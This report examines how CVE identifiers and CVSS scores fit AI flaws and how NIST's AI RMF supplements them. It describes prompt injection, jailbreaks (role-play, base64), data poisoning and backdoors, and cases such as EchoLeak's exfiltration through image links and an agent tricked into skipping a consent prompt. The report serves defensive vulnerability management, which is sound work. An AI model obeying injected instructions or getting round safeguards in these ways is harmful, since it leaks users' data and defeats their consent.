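# The limits of CVE and CVSS for AI systems, and how the NIST AI Risk Management Framework can supplement them

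## What CVE, CVSS and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework are

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is an international programme that gives each publicly disclosed security flaw in a software or hardware product its own identifier, so that suppliers, researchers and system administrators know they are discussing the same flaw. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of such flaws on a scale from 0 to 10. FIRST, an association of incident-response teams, maintains it. CVE dates from 1999 and CVSS from 2005, and security teams use both to decide what to patch first. Both were designed for conventional software. AI systems also contain trained models, which can fail in ways that no programmer wrote and no patch fully removes. The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a guide for organisations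 that build or use AI systems. It starts with the system and the setting in which it is used, rather than with individual flaws as CVE and CVSS do.

### One flaw, from discovery to patch

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a security researcher is testing version 4.1 of a document converter, which companies run on their servers to turn uploaded files into PDFs. She finds that a file with a false length in its header makes the program write past the end of a block of memory. By putting the right bytes in the file, she can run her own commands on the server. The attack works every time she sends that file to version 4.1.

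She is the finder, and she reports the flaw privately to the supplier. The next step is to get a CVE identifier for the flaw. Only a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation authorised to assign CVE identifiers within a stated scope, can assign one. Many suppliers are CNAs for their own products. Some open-source foundations, national response teams and companies that run bug bounties are also CNAs. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) give the CNA with the most fitting scope, often the supplier, the first chance to assign. If the supplier is not a CNA, the finder can turn to MITRE, the non-profit organisation that serves as the programme's secretariat and as a CNA of last resort. MITRE prefers to hear from the supplier, but it accepts a request from the finder if the supplier is unwilling or cannot be reached.

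Here the supplier is a CNA. It confirms the flaw, assigns CVE-1900-4101 (the programme sets aside the 1900 prefix for examples) and must give the identifier to the finder. At first the identifier is only reserved. The CVE Program's podcast *CVE Records States and Tags* lists two other states, published and rejected. The finder and supplier commonly agree to keep the flaw private while engineers write a fix, but the programme doesn't impose a disclosure policy.

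On the agreed day, the supplier releases version 4.2, issues a security advisory and publishes the CVE record. The CVE Program recommends that a CNA publish the record within 24 hours of making the identifier public, and requires it within 72. The record must name at least one affected product, give the type or cause of the flaw, describe the flaw in prose and link to a public source other than itself. It should also list the fixed versions. CNAs normally take the type from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of kinds of mistake. The flaw in this example is an out-of-bounds write.

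Someone, often the CNA, also has to score the vulnerability. Under CVSS, the scorer answers a fixed set of questions about the attack and its effects, and a formula turns the answers into a number. An attacker can reach the converter over the network, needs no password or help from a user, and gains control of the machine, so the vulnerability has a base score of 9.8 in CVSS version 3.1.

The record then reaches the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), where NIST staff enrich it with details such as severity scores and lists of affected products. They used to aim to do this for every record. NIST (2026) reported that submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and that its staff could not clear their backlog even after enriching nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. Since 15 April 2026, they have instead worked through a priority list. According to Infosecurity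 Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, the list covers flaws that the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists as known to be exploited, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in software that a 2021 executive order classes as critical. Other records stay in the database but must wait for enrichment. NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own score where the CNA has supplied one, so the CNA's score is now often the only one a user sees.

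The last person in the chain is the user, here an administrator. Her scanner compares the software on the company's machines with the affected versions and finds 4.1 on two servers. She installs 4.2, and the finder's file now produces only an error message.

### What that path takes for granted

The process worked because the flaw was in a particular version of a named product, so the record could name the product and the administrator could look for version 4.1. It also worked because the file's effect on a given version is always the same. The supplier could reproduce the fault from the report and later use the same file to confirm the fix. Some bugs in ordinary software are harder to reproduce because they depend on the exact timing of two operations and appear once in a thousand runs. Even then, the cause is in lines of code that an engineer can find and rewrite.

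The path also ends with a supplier who can fix the product, though the CVE Program tells CNAs to assign identifiers whether or not a fix exists, even for products that no longer receive fixes. Fixes still matter when a CNA decides whether two problems count as one vulnerability or two, because a main test is whether a supplier could fix each independently. They also matter to the administrator, who without one can't just install an update and faces a harder choice between switching the product off, isolating it and accepting the risk.

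### The parts of an AI system

How well an AI system fits this path depends on which part of the system has failed. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, divides an AI system into the data, the model, the processes for training, testing and deploying the model, and the wider software around it. A chatbot that answers questions about a company's documents has all four parts.

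An AI system begins with training data. This is mostly text that the developer has gathered from the internet, followed by smaller sets of examples and ratings that steer the model towards the behaviour the developer wants. Training turns the data into weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine how the model responds to an input. Loading and serving software reads the weights into memory, passes requests to the model and returns the output. The application built around the model adds a system prompt, which is a block of standing instructions in plain language. It may also fetch documents for the model to read or connect it to tools such as email, a database or a command line. A model that acts through tools is an agent.

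The loading and serving software, the application and the tools are ordinary code. A memory error in any of them is the same kind of flaw as the one in the document converter, and Vassilev and colleagues note that AI inherits many weaknesses of the traditional software supply chain because it is software. The training data and the weights are different from code. No one wrote the weights line by line, and an engineer cannot open the file and find the passage responsible for a bad answer. Vassilev and colleagues warn that organisations may be unable to audit weights in the way they can often audit open-source code. A developer writes and edits the system prompt much like code, but it takes effect only through the weights, so a sentence that forbids some behaviour tends to make the behaviour rarer without ruling it out.

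A chatbot may also have more than one supplier, with one company training the model, a second adapting it and a third building the application. When the chatbot misbehaves, it can be unclear which of them has something to fix.

### Attacks on models

Vassilev and colleagues also give standard names to attacks that exploit a model's statistical nature and don't require a bug in the surrounding code.

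In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that a trained model produces a wrong output. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Small changes to an image have led classifiers to classify stop signs as speed limit signs. In these cases the software does not crash, and its code runs as the programmers intended.

Poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker controls either part of the training data (data poisoning) or the model's weights (model poisoning). One way to poison a model is to offer a doctored version for others to download. Data poisoning can be cheap, because some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy a few of the listed domains and change their content. The aim is often to create a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a square of white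 pixels or a certain phrase. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors survived later fine-tuning and additional safety training.

Extraction attacks obtain information that the developer or operator meant to keep private. Language models memorise some of their training data, and an attacker who supplies the start of a passage can sometimes get the model to output the rest, including personal details. Some models have revealed information such as email addresses at rates above 8%, though they did not always link it to the right person. In model extraction, attackers query a model repeatedly to try to recover its architecture or weights. They typically end up with a different model that performs about as well on the same task, which may be enough for a thief or help in preparing further attacks.

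Prompt injection is text in a model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. It is possible because a language model receives its instructions and its data through one channel. Suppose an assistant summarises incoming email, and a stranger sends a message containing an order to forward the user's last ten messages to an outside address. The order is only part of the text to summarise, but the model may act on it. This is indirect prompt injection, because the text arrives in an email, web page or document that the attacker controls. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the assistant. Vassilev and colleagues compare the underlying flaw to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone enters database commands into a form field. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the commands and the data separately, but language models have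 no equally firm way to separate instructions from data.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Some attackers ask the model to play a character without scruples, while others put the request in an encoding such as base64, which the model can read but its safety training may not have covered. In a jailbreak the attacker is the user, whereas in indirect prompt injection the user is usually a victim. Injected text may also contain a jailbreak. Preventing jailbreaks completely may be impossible. Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that as long as a model has any probability of showing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt exists that will trigger it.

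Many of these attacks work on some attempts and fail on others, so researchers report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. The document converter example did not need such a figure. The taxonomy also has its own identifiers. NISTAML.018, for example, stands for prompt injection wherever it occurs, so it is closer to an entry in the CWE catalogue than to a CVE identifier, which identifies one flaw in particular products.

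### Failures without an attacker

Vassilev and colleagues leave out failures that involve no attacker, such as inaccuracy. These can matter just as much to the people affected. A language model may cite a court case that does not exist in the same confident tone it uses for real ones. A model that performed well at launch may also get worse as real-world conditions become less like its training data.

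*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a case from the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), an open catalogue of AI flaws. The case concerns a widely available model that rates the sentiment of English sentences as positive or negative. In 2022 a Twitter user showed that its rating of the neutral phrase "This film was filmed in [country]" was biased by the country named, using India and Iraq as examples. The model's documentation now lists this as a known bias, which is a useful warning but doesn't change the model's behaviour. AVID files the case under ethics, one of its three domains alongside security and performance.

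Some failures do far more damage. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm and near-harm involving AI, includes a case in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian and another in which a facial recognition system contributed to a wrongful arrest. Krawczyk and colleagues report that the database held 1,366 distinct incidents in March 2026. That count depends on what people notice and submit, and it includes deliberate misuse as well as accidents, so it cannot be used as a failure rate.

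### Severity and risk

Severity is how bad a flaw's technical effects are if someone exploits it. Risk combines how likely a harmful event is in a given deployment with how much harm it would do. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines risk in much the same way.

Suppose one company lets anyone on the internet upload files to the document converter, while another runs it on an isolated machine for files that its own staff have written. Both have version 4.1, and the base score is 9.8 for both, but the risks differ. The first company estimates a 20% chance of a break-in over the next year and damage of $1 million. Multiplying the two, which is the simplest way to combine them, gives an expected loss of $200,000. The second estimates a 0.1% chance and damage of $50,000, so its expected loss is $50. All four inputs are guesses, and real estimates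 would be rough too, but the gap is 4,000 to 1, so the first company's expected loss would still be larger even if the estimates were quite far off. The NVD's new priorities already lean towards risk, because they depend on whether attackers are using a flaw and where the software runs, rather than on a high score.

Risk can also exist without a severity score. The biased sentiment model does little harm in a student's project, but if an immigration office used it to sort applicants' letters, its bias could affect thousands of people without a security breach.

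The AI RMF is meant for judgements of this second kind. NIST published it in January 2023, at the direction of Congress, for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI in any sector. It is voluntary, and each organisation decides how much risk to accept. NIST groups the work under four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. These roughly cover, in order, who is responsible, what the system is for and whom it affects, how large the risks are, and what to do about them. The risks include harms to individuals, communities and society as well as to the organisation itself. NIST is revising the framework, according to a notice on the web page for its *Executive Summary* (2023). The notice cites the AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

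## Which AI flaws can receive a CVE identifier

The CVE Program has no separate test for AI flaws. Its current rules, in force since 25 August 2026, mention AI only once, in rule 4.2.3, which forbids a CNA to grant or refuse an identifier solely because of the type of technology. A flaw in a chatbot therefore has to pass the same test as the flaw in the document converter. However, the rules were written mostly with other kinds of flaws in mind. Their examples include buffer overflows, outdated encryption and jammed radio signals, so a CNA has to interpret the rules a good deal to apply them to an AI flaw.

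### The admission test

The CVE definition of a vulnerability has two parts. The first is an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit, with a negative effect on confidentiality, integrity or availability. The second is a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". Only a semicolon joins the two parts, so it is unclear whether a flaw must meet both or just one. The second part is broader, because almost any product has some implicit rule about who may do what.

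Confidentiality means that only authorized people can read the data, integrity means that only authorized people can change it, and availability means that the service keeps running. Integrity is the difficult term to apply to AI. In conventional security, an integrity violation normally means that someone has altered data or code without permission. Vassilev and colleagues also use the term for attacks that make a model give wrong outputs. By that definition, making a car misread a road sign would count, even though the attacker has not altered the car's data or code.

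A CVE identifier also requires an instance of the flaw in a particular product. The CWE catalogue has an entry for the general finding that language models obey injected instructions, but that finding can't receive a CVE identifier on its own.

Narrower rules then limit the definition. Under rule 4.1.2, a CNA should not treat a behaviour as a vulnerability if it has no security impact. The examples of impact are more access for an attacker, less availability of the target, and any other violation of security policy, which again includes implicit policies.

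Rule 4.1.6, reworded in the 2026 revision, covers defences that are widely known to be imperfect. An antivirus program will always miss some viruses, so a CNA should not assign an identifier each time someone writes a virus that gets through. The rule's exceptions include defences that are fundamentally ineffective and those with a specific implementation bug, such as an antivirus program skipping any file with a name longer than 200 characters.

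Rule 4.1.7 forbids CVE identifiers for general-purpose malicious code. Under rule 4.1.8, however, a CNA may assign one when someone has modified a legitimate product to make it malicious, for instance by adding a backdoor to an update.

Under rule 4.1.9, CNAs count vulnerabilities by whether they can be fixed independently, a test that is awkward to apply to a model. Suppose a researcher finds 200 phrasings that make an assistant leak a document. If one change to the application's code stops all 200, they count as one vulnerability. If the supplier can only retrain the model, nobody knows in advance which phrasings will still work, and it is hard to say what fixing them "independently" would mean. A CNA that can't tell whether the fixes are independent should assign a single identifier. If some phrasings still work after the retraining, the CNA may treat them as a new vulnerability with a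 new identifier, or keep using the old one.

Two more rules affect AI systems in particular. A CNA should not assign identifiers for products that were never publicly available, so even a severe flaw in a model that a bank builds for its own staff should not receive one. A CNA that can't reach a clear decision after a reasonable, good-faith effort should assign the identifier anyway, so that people can discuss the "vulnerability-like" issue under one name. Most of the rules in this part of the document are recommendations or permissions, so two careful CNAs could disagree about the same AI flaw.

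### Six flaws under the rules

Unsafe model loading is the easy case for assigning a CVE identifier. Many developers have distributed weights in pickle, a Python format that can hold instructions as well as numbers. Software that loads a pickle file also runs its instructions, so an attacker can run commands on someone's machine by getting them to load a doctored file. The attacker gains access, the flaw is in a named version of the loading software, and the supplier can fix it by switching to a format that holds only numbers. However, Python's documentation warns people not to load pickle files from sources they don't trust, and a CNA may decide that a well-documented and widely known default is not a vulnerability. The doctored file gets no identifier of its own because it is malicious code.

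Indirect prompt injection that leaks data usually qualifies as well. In the earlier example, a stranger's message makes the email assistant forward ten private messages to an outside address. This breaches confidentiality and violates the implicit policy that sending someone an email doesn't entitle you to read their mailbox. The finder has shown that private mail leaks because the application lets the model send mail to any address without asking. If the finder had shown only that a message can get past the assistant's filter for injected instructions, the supplier could rightly object that all such filters are imperfect and that rule 4.1.6 therefore applies.

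The CVE Program's AI Working Group seems to have made about the same distinction. *No CVE No Problem*, an article by the security company Zafran, reports that the group formed in August 2024 and soon separated two kinds of prompt injection. Prompt injection that merely bypasses detection generally gets no identifier, while prompt injection that exposes personal data or hidden functions can get one.

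CNAs already publish records for flaws of this sort. One from August 2026, in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, covers a tool that lets agents built with Amazon's Strands software run Python code. The tool normally asks a human for consent, but an attacker could use a crafted prompt to make the agent call it through a second tool, with an extra setting that skipped the consent request. As with the document converter, the record lists the affected versions (all before 0.8.5) and includes advice to upgrade. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* has a GitLab record of the same type with equally exact version numbers.

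A jailbreak is harder to classify as a vulnerability. Suppose a user persuades a public chatbot to explain how to pick a lock. He has not read anyone else's data or gained new access, and the service is still running. He has broken the developer's usage policy, but that is hard to call a security policy. Even if a CNA treated it as one, rule 4.1.6 would probably still be an obstacle, because training a model to refuse is an imperfect defence. The rule might not apply, though, since it covers "detection or exploit mitigation techniques" and refusal training is not obviously either.

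A critic could also use the exception in rule 4.1.6 to argue that every jailbreak qualifies, because if some prompt will always get through, refusal training may be fundamentally ineffective. Nearly every language model would then need an identifier, and its users would learn nothing they could act on.

Some jailbreaks have a stronger case for a CVE identifier. If a supplier's content filter checks only the first 2,000 characters of a message, a user who puts a forbidden request after them is exploiting a specific bug. The exception for faulty implementations then applies, though the CNA still has to find a security impact. That impact is obvious if the chatbot is an agent connected to a company database and the jailbreak gets it to return records that the user has no right to see.

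Whether a classifier's weakness to adversarial images can receive a CVE identifier depends largely on what the classifier is used for. If a photo library files an altered picture of a cat under dogs, the error has no security impact in any ordinary sense. If the same technique fools the face-recognition lock on a phone, a stranger gains access, which is the first example of impact in rule 4.1.2. But face matching is also a form of detection with a known error rate, so the CNA has to judge whether the attacker has found a flaw in this lock or just one of its expected errors. An altered stop sign that a car's classifier misreads could get someone killed, but the attacker has no access to the car, so the most likely way to justify an identifier is to read "integrity" in the broad sense.

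A backdoored weight file can closely resemble ordinary software tampering. Suppose an attacker breaks into a developer's account and replaces version 2 of a popular model with a copy that approves any invoice containing a certain phrase. The product has a name, a bad version and a clean version to restore, and rule 4.1.8 permits an identifier without requiring one. The case is less clear if the attacker publishes the poisoned model under his own name. He hasn't modified a legitimate product, so the ban on identifiers for malicious code seems to fit better. If an honest developer trains on data that someone else has poisoned, neither rule fits well, and the CNA has to return to the definition of a vulnerability. The model arguably meets it, since anyone who knows the trigger can exploit it.

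Bias in a hiring model that ranks women below equally qualified men does not qualify for a CVE identifier. There is no attacker, no data leaks, and the service runs normally. The bias could harm thousands of applicants and break discrimination law, but that is not a security impact. The advice to assign an identifier when in doubt doesn't apply, because this case is clear. If the employer built the model for its own use, the model would be outside the CVE system anyway. The same product could still contain a flaw that qualifies. For example, an applicant might hide white text in a CV that instructs the model to rank it first. This is indirect prompt injection, and it lets an outsider tamper with the employer's results.

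### Models, or the software around them

In the clearest of these cases, the flaw was in code around the model. NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and publishes models and the software for running them, argues that CVEs should generally be assigned to such code rather than to models. Its *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* sorts the CVEs proposed for models into three groups. Some describe flaws in the application or in the framework, the software library that loads and runs the model. Others describe tampering in the supply chain, which NVIDIA would rather handle by checking where data and weights come from. The rest describe statistical behaviour, such as memorising training data or misreading adversarial inputs, which NVIDIA does not regard as a vulnerability.

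Its main analogy is blind SQL injection, in which an attacker uses a web form to extract data from a database one bit at a time. The database processes the queries as designed, and the fault is in the application that passed them on. A model that responds to an adversarial input is likewise performing inference (computing an output from an input) as designed. The application should have restricted access or detected the suspicious queries.

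NVIDIA proposes two questions for disputed cases. The first is whether the model has failed at its intended inference in a way that violates a security property. The second is whether the problem is unique to that model, so that an identifier would help users recognise and fix it. NVIDIA holds that the answer to both is almost always no. Anyone with unrestricted access to a model can try to copy it, extract its training data or feed it adversarial inputs, so a CVE record confirming this for one model adds no new information.

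According to NVIDIA, if someone copies a model by querying it, the service should have limited the queries or withheld details such as the numerical scores behind each word. If a model reproduces passages from its training data, NVIDIA's remedy is to monitor queries or use differential privacy, a mathematical technique that limits how much any single record can influence the results. NVIDIA counts both remedies as measures for the surrounding system. That is debatable for differential privacy, because developers usually apply it during training, so it affects the model's weights.

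NVIDIA makes one exception, for deliberate poisoning. A poisoned weight file is a discrete object with a reproducible fault, so users can check whether they have it and remove it. Even in this case, NVIDIA thinks supply-chain checks will often work better than a CVE identifier.

NVIDIA makes a good case that separate CVE records for jailbreaks would be of little use. An administrator who learns from ten records that ten language models can be jailbroken has nothing to install, and her scanner would keep reporting all ten for as long as she used the models. The argument is weaker as a reading of the CVE rules. NVIDIA describes CVE as a system for discrete, fixable weaknesses, but the rules call for identifiers whether or not a fix exists, and no rule requires a flaw to be unique to one product.

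Rule 4.2.14 covers products that are vulnerable because of something they depend on. Suppose fifty applications use the same model, and all fifty leak data after a prompt injection. If there is a secure way to use the model, a CNA must assign a separate identifier to each application it knows to be vulnerable, because each developer could have used the model properly. If there is no secure way, a CNA must assign a single identifier for the shared problem, which would in effect be an identifier for the model. A CNA that isn't sure should assign separate identifiers.

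The comparison with databases is weaker here because programmers have a secure way to use a database but no equally firm way to keep instructions and data apart in a language model. A developer can restrict what the model can do, for instance by preventing an assistant that reads strangers' email from sending email. Whether identifiers belong to applications or to models depends largely on whether such restrictions count as a secure way to use the model. If that is unclear, the rule leads to NVIDIA's answer.

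The CVE Board, which approves the rules, had already discussed the question in the spring of 2024. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024), Board members held a workshop after a conference in Raleigh, where they sorted examples of AI "vulnerabilities" and tried the then-proposed CNA rules on them. They saw no reason they could not assign identifiers to vulnerabilities in large language models. This conclusion can be reconciled with NVIDIA's position, since few flaws in models may qualify even if models have no exemption. But a CNA that cited NVIDIA's position to refuse every request involving a model would conflict with the Board's conclusion, and probably with rule 4.2.3.

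The AI Working Group has since tried to turn the Board's conclusion into practical guidance. In January, it was drafting a statement of the programme's position, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025). In February, it published a blog post and worked with a sister group revising the CWE catalogue for AI, according to that month's minutes. The CVE Program recorded that by June the group had collected a sample of existing AI-related records and was writing a playbook on how to triage AI-related flaws and assign identifiers.

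The group presented a draft of the playbook to the Board on 1 October 2025. The CVE Program's minutes describe it as focused on unsafe model loading and prompt injection, and intended for organisations that release products containing AI. The group stressed that most issues arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves, which is close to NVIDIA's view. Participants discussed the need for precise guidance on what separates a vulnerability from a weakness or an exploit, and the Board had not yet decided whether the playbook should be a white paper or a blog post. The August 2026 revision of the rules added no AI-specific criteria, so CNAs are still bound only by the general ones.

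### How suppliers apply the rules

The supplier is often the CNA with the first chance to assign a CVE identifier, so it often decides whether its own product has a vulnerability. When a supplier finds that a vulnerability exists, other CNAs should agree. No equivalent rule covers a supplier's finding that none exists.

OpenAI's CVE policy, published in November 2025, excludes what the company calls AI model safety vulnerabilities, which include jailbreaks, hallucinations (confident false statements) and policy bypasses (OpenAI, 2025). This exclusion mostly follows from the rules on security impact and imperfect defences. OpenAI asks people to report these problems through separate channels. The policy also excludes misconfigurations and flaws that OpenAI finds through its standard internal security work. The exclusion of misconfigurations may be too broad, because under rule 4.1.3 CNAs should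 treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities.

A larger gap arises because OpenAI will generally assign CVE identifiers to flaws in software it distributes, but not to server-side issues. Many people use its models only as a service on OpenAI's own machines. If a flaw let one ChatGPT user read another's conversations, OpenAI would generally fix it without assigning an identifier, even though the flaw plainly breached confidentiality.

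There is a case for this, because a CVE record is mainly useful when somebody other than the supplier has to act, and only OpenAI can patch its servers. The CVE rules partly reflect this reasoning, since they recommend disclosure and an identifier when others need to act or assess their own risk. But they recommend the same for any vulnerability that could cause significant harm, and customers whose conversations had leaked would surely have some risk to assess. The rules also require a special tag for records about products that exist only as hosted services, so such records are possible. Under rule 4.2.3, neither cloud technology nor AI can be the sole basis for deciding whether to assign an identifier. OpenAI's use of "generally" presumably allows for exceptions.

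Microsoft took the other course with EchoLeak, a flaw that Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a user's email and documents. An attacker could email instructions worded as if for a human reader, which got them past Microsoft's filter for injected prompts. When the recipient later asked Copilot a related question, the assistant would retrieve the email, follow the instructions and put private data into the web address of an image. The user's browser would then send the data to the attacker when it tried to fetch the image.

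Microsoft published CVE-2025-32711 in June 2025, even though it had fixed the flaw on its own servers and customers had nothing to install. Under rule 4.1.6, getting past the filter would not have been enough for an identifier, but the attack also exposed private data and relied on how the application handled links and images, which engineers can change. Under OpenAI's policy, a flaw like this would probably not have received an identifier. The results of searching the CVE list for a supplier's name therefore depend on the supplier's policy as well as its products.

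A researcher whose report a supplier rejects has some recourse if the flaw is already public. The decision passes to a Root, an organisation that oversees a group of CNAs, if the CNA declines to assign an identifier, does not respond within 72 hours or has announced in advance that it will not assign one. If the Root determines that the flaw is a vulnerability, it must direct another CNA to assign the identifier. OpenAI's stance on server-side flaws looks a lot like an advance refusal, so a researcher who has published such a flaw could ask a Root to decide.

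For an unpublished flaw, a finder who disagrees with a CNA that there is no vulnerability has to go through a dispute procedure, which can be messy. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for January describe a case in which a vendor at first did not consider a reported issue a vulnerability. A second CNA sided with the researcher, brought in MITRE and eventually published the record itself. Participants heard that the 72 hours for assigning an identifier start only once a CNA has determined that there is a vulnerability, not when the report arrives, and they acknowledged that unclear wording can cause misunderstandings about this. Some also said that it can be hard to decide what is a vulnerability when the guidance doesn't clearly cover the situation. The minutes don't name the parties or indicate that AI was involved, but the guidance doesn't clearly cover many AI flaws either.

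CNAs also have less time for hard cases than they used to. The CVE Program (2026) recorded in its notes on a July forum that some participants had seen reports increase tenfold or more now that people use AI to look for bugs in all kinds of software. They said the extra work included deciding whether a report qualifies for an identifier. CNAs have to handle borderline AI flaws, on which they should ideally consult their peers, as part of this same workload.

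### How many AI flaws the CVE list contains

AI flaws that have received CVE identifiers are hard to count. Without AI tags on CVE records, a researcher has to work out from the wording of each record whether it concerns AI. In the spring of 2025, the AI Working Group was due to review a proposal to add such tags (CVE Program, 2025).

Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, sorted about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025 into non-AI flaws, flaws in the AI supply chain and adversarial AI flaws. There were too many to read by hand, so he built a classifier from several AI agents in what he calls an actor-critic pattern, in which one component proposes an answer and another criticises it. The classifier then matched the adversarial flaws to the types of attack in Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy.

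It labelled about 1.57% of the records, or roughly 2,000, as relevant to AI. About two thirds of these (1.05% of all records, or some 1,340) were traditional vulnerabilities in the AI supply chain. The rest (0.52% of all records, or about 670) were adversarial flaws. Adversarial flaws began to receive more attention from 2024, but some types of attack in the taxonomy still had few records.

The two-to-one ratio is roughly what one would expect, because under the rules a memory error in a model server qualifies for an identifier far more easily than a jailbreak does. For the same reason, the 0.52% figure can't show how common adversarial attacks are. CNAs never assigned identifiers to most jailbreaks, so Maugeri's count leaves them out.

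The figures also depend on a classifier that can make mistakes, and because AI flaws are rare in the list, even a small error rate can greatly distort the figures. If the classifier wrongly put one in every 500 non-AI records into the adversarial group, it would add about 250 false entries, more than a third of that group's total. A language model might make this mistake with a website plug-in that has an ordinary bug in its login page, by giving too much weight to "AI" in the plug-in's name.

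Errors in the other direction are just as plausible, because CVE descriptions are often only a sentence or two long, and a record that mentions "crafted input" may not reveal that the input was a prompt. A critic built from the same kind of language model as the classifier may make the same mistake and approve the result. Maugeri recommends using the full text of security advisories and more capable language models, which should help with the short descriptions. It is safest to conclude only that AI flaws made up a very small part of the list in those years and that most of them were conventional bugs.

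### Records outside the CVE list

Flaws without CVE identifiers still need a public record, if only so that the next buyer of a biased model can find out about the bias. The biased hiring model could have an entry in the AI Vulnerability Database, alongside the sentiment model. But the database is tiny compared with the CVE list, and suppliers have no duty to report flaws to it, so a company that finds no entry for a model learns very little about that model. Vulnerability scanners generally work from CVE identifiers, so someone also has to remember to check the database separately.

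*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a more ambitious reporting system for flaws in general-purpose AI, covering safety and other harms as well as security. It would begin with a standard report form and agreed rules of conduct for researchers, so that developers could reproduce a problem and judge it more quickly.

They also ask developers to open their disclosure programmes to this wider range of flaws, and to promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. Without this promise, a researcher who tests a chatbot for bias or jailbreaks may be breaking its terms of service and could lose access.

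Their third proposal is for shared infrastructure to pass reports on to everyone whom a flaw may affect. CVE partly does this by giving a single identifier to a flaw in code that several suppliers share. An AI flaw can affect a wider range of suppliers, because a jailbreak written for one company's model often works on other companies' models that share no code or weights with it. Without shared infrastructure, the researcher who finds the jailbreak would have to guess which companies to tell and contact each one separately.

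A system this broad would need many people to sort the reports. CNAs can quickly reject a complaint about a rude or mistaken chatbot because it has no security impact. Under Longpre and colleagues' plan, someone would have to read the complaint, try to reproduce the problem and decide how much it matters.

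## How CVSS scores are calculated and who supplies them

Once a flaw has a CVE identifier, someone has to rate its severity. In CVSS, the scorer does this by answering a set of questions called "metrics". The answers determine the score, so two people get different scores only if they answer differently.

CVSS 4.0 is the latest version, but 3.1 is still widely used. According to NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*, NVD analysts use 3.1 to score records that fall within their priorities and arrive without a score.

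### The version 3.1 formula

FIRST defines eight base metrics. Every answer has a numerical value except the answer for scope, which decides which form of the formula applies.

| Metric | What the scorer decides | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | How close the attacker has to be | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.2 |
| Attack complexity | Whether success depends on conditions the attacker can't control | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
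| Privileges required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, low 0.62 (0.68 if scope changes), high 0.27 (0.5 if scope changes) |
| User interaction | Whether another person has to do something | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Scope | Whether the damage crosses a security boundary | Unchanged or changed |
| Confidentiality, integrity and availability (three metrics) | How much of each the victim loses | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

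Scope changes if, for example, code that should stay inside a sandbox can reach the operating system around it.

The three kinds of loss go into an impact sub-score (ISS), from which the scorer calculates the impact:

- ISS = 1 − (1 − Confidentiality) × (1 − Integrity) × (1 − Availability)
- Impact, scope unchanged = 6.42 × ISS
- Impact, scope changed = 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)¹⁵

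The four metrics about the attack give the exploitability:

- Exploitability = 8.22 × Attack vector × Attack complexity × Privileges required × User interaction

If the impact is zero or less, the base score is 0. Otherwise:

- Base score, scope unchanged = Impact + Exploitability
- Base score, scope changed = 1.08 × (Impact + Exploitability)

The scorer caps the result at 10 and rounds it up to the next tenth, so 4.02 becomes 4.1 but 4.00 stays at 4.0. Scores of 0.1 to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 to 10.0 critical.

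Each additional loss adds less than the one before. With scope unchanged, one high impact contributes 3.6 points, two contribute 5.2 and three contribute 5.9. Three low impacts together contribute 3.4, slightly less than a single high one. The document converter had the worst possible rating for everything except scope, which gives 5.87 + 3.89 = 9.76, or 9.8 after rounding, the highest score a flaw can get without a change in scope.

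The constants are less precise than they look. FIRST's CVSS group assigned answers and a severity band to real vulnerabilities, then worked with the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula until its scores roughly matched the bands. The group accepted deviations of up to 0.5, so a combination that the experts considered high may score from 6.6 to 9.3. The formula therefore summarizes expert opinion, and there is no independent measure of severity to check it against. A difference of 0.1 or 0.2 between two flaws means very little, even if it puts them in different bands.

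Base scoring also relies on deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The scorer assumes that the attacker has already found the flaw and knows the target well. If the attack works only in a certain configuration, the scorer assumes the product is configured that way. The scorer rates impact as the reasonable worst case across all the environments where the product runs.

### GitLab's prompt injection

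CVE-2024-3303 is a flaw in GitLab, a platform where programmers store code and discuss tasks in threads called issues. An attacker could use prompt injection to obtain the contents of a private issue. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* includes the record GitLab published in February 2025, which contains GitLab's own answers to the eight questions.

GitLab rated the attack as possible over a network, with high complexity. The attacker needs low privileges (probably an ordinary account) and some action by another user. The scope is unchanged, the impact on confidentiality and integrity is high, and there is no impact on availability. The calculation is:

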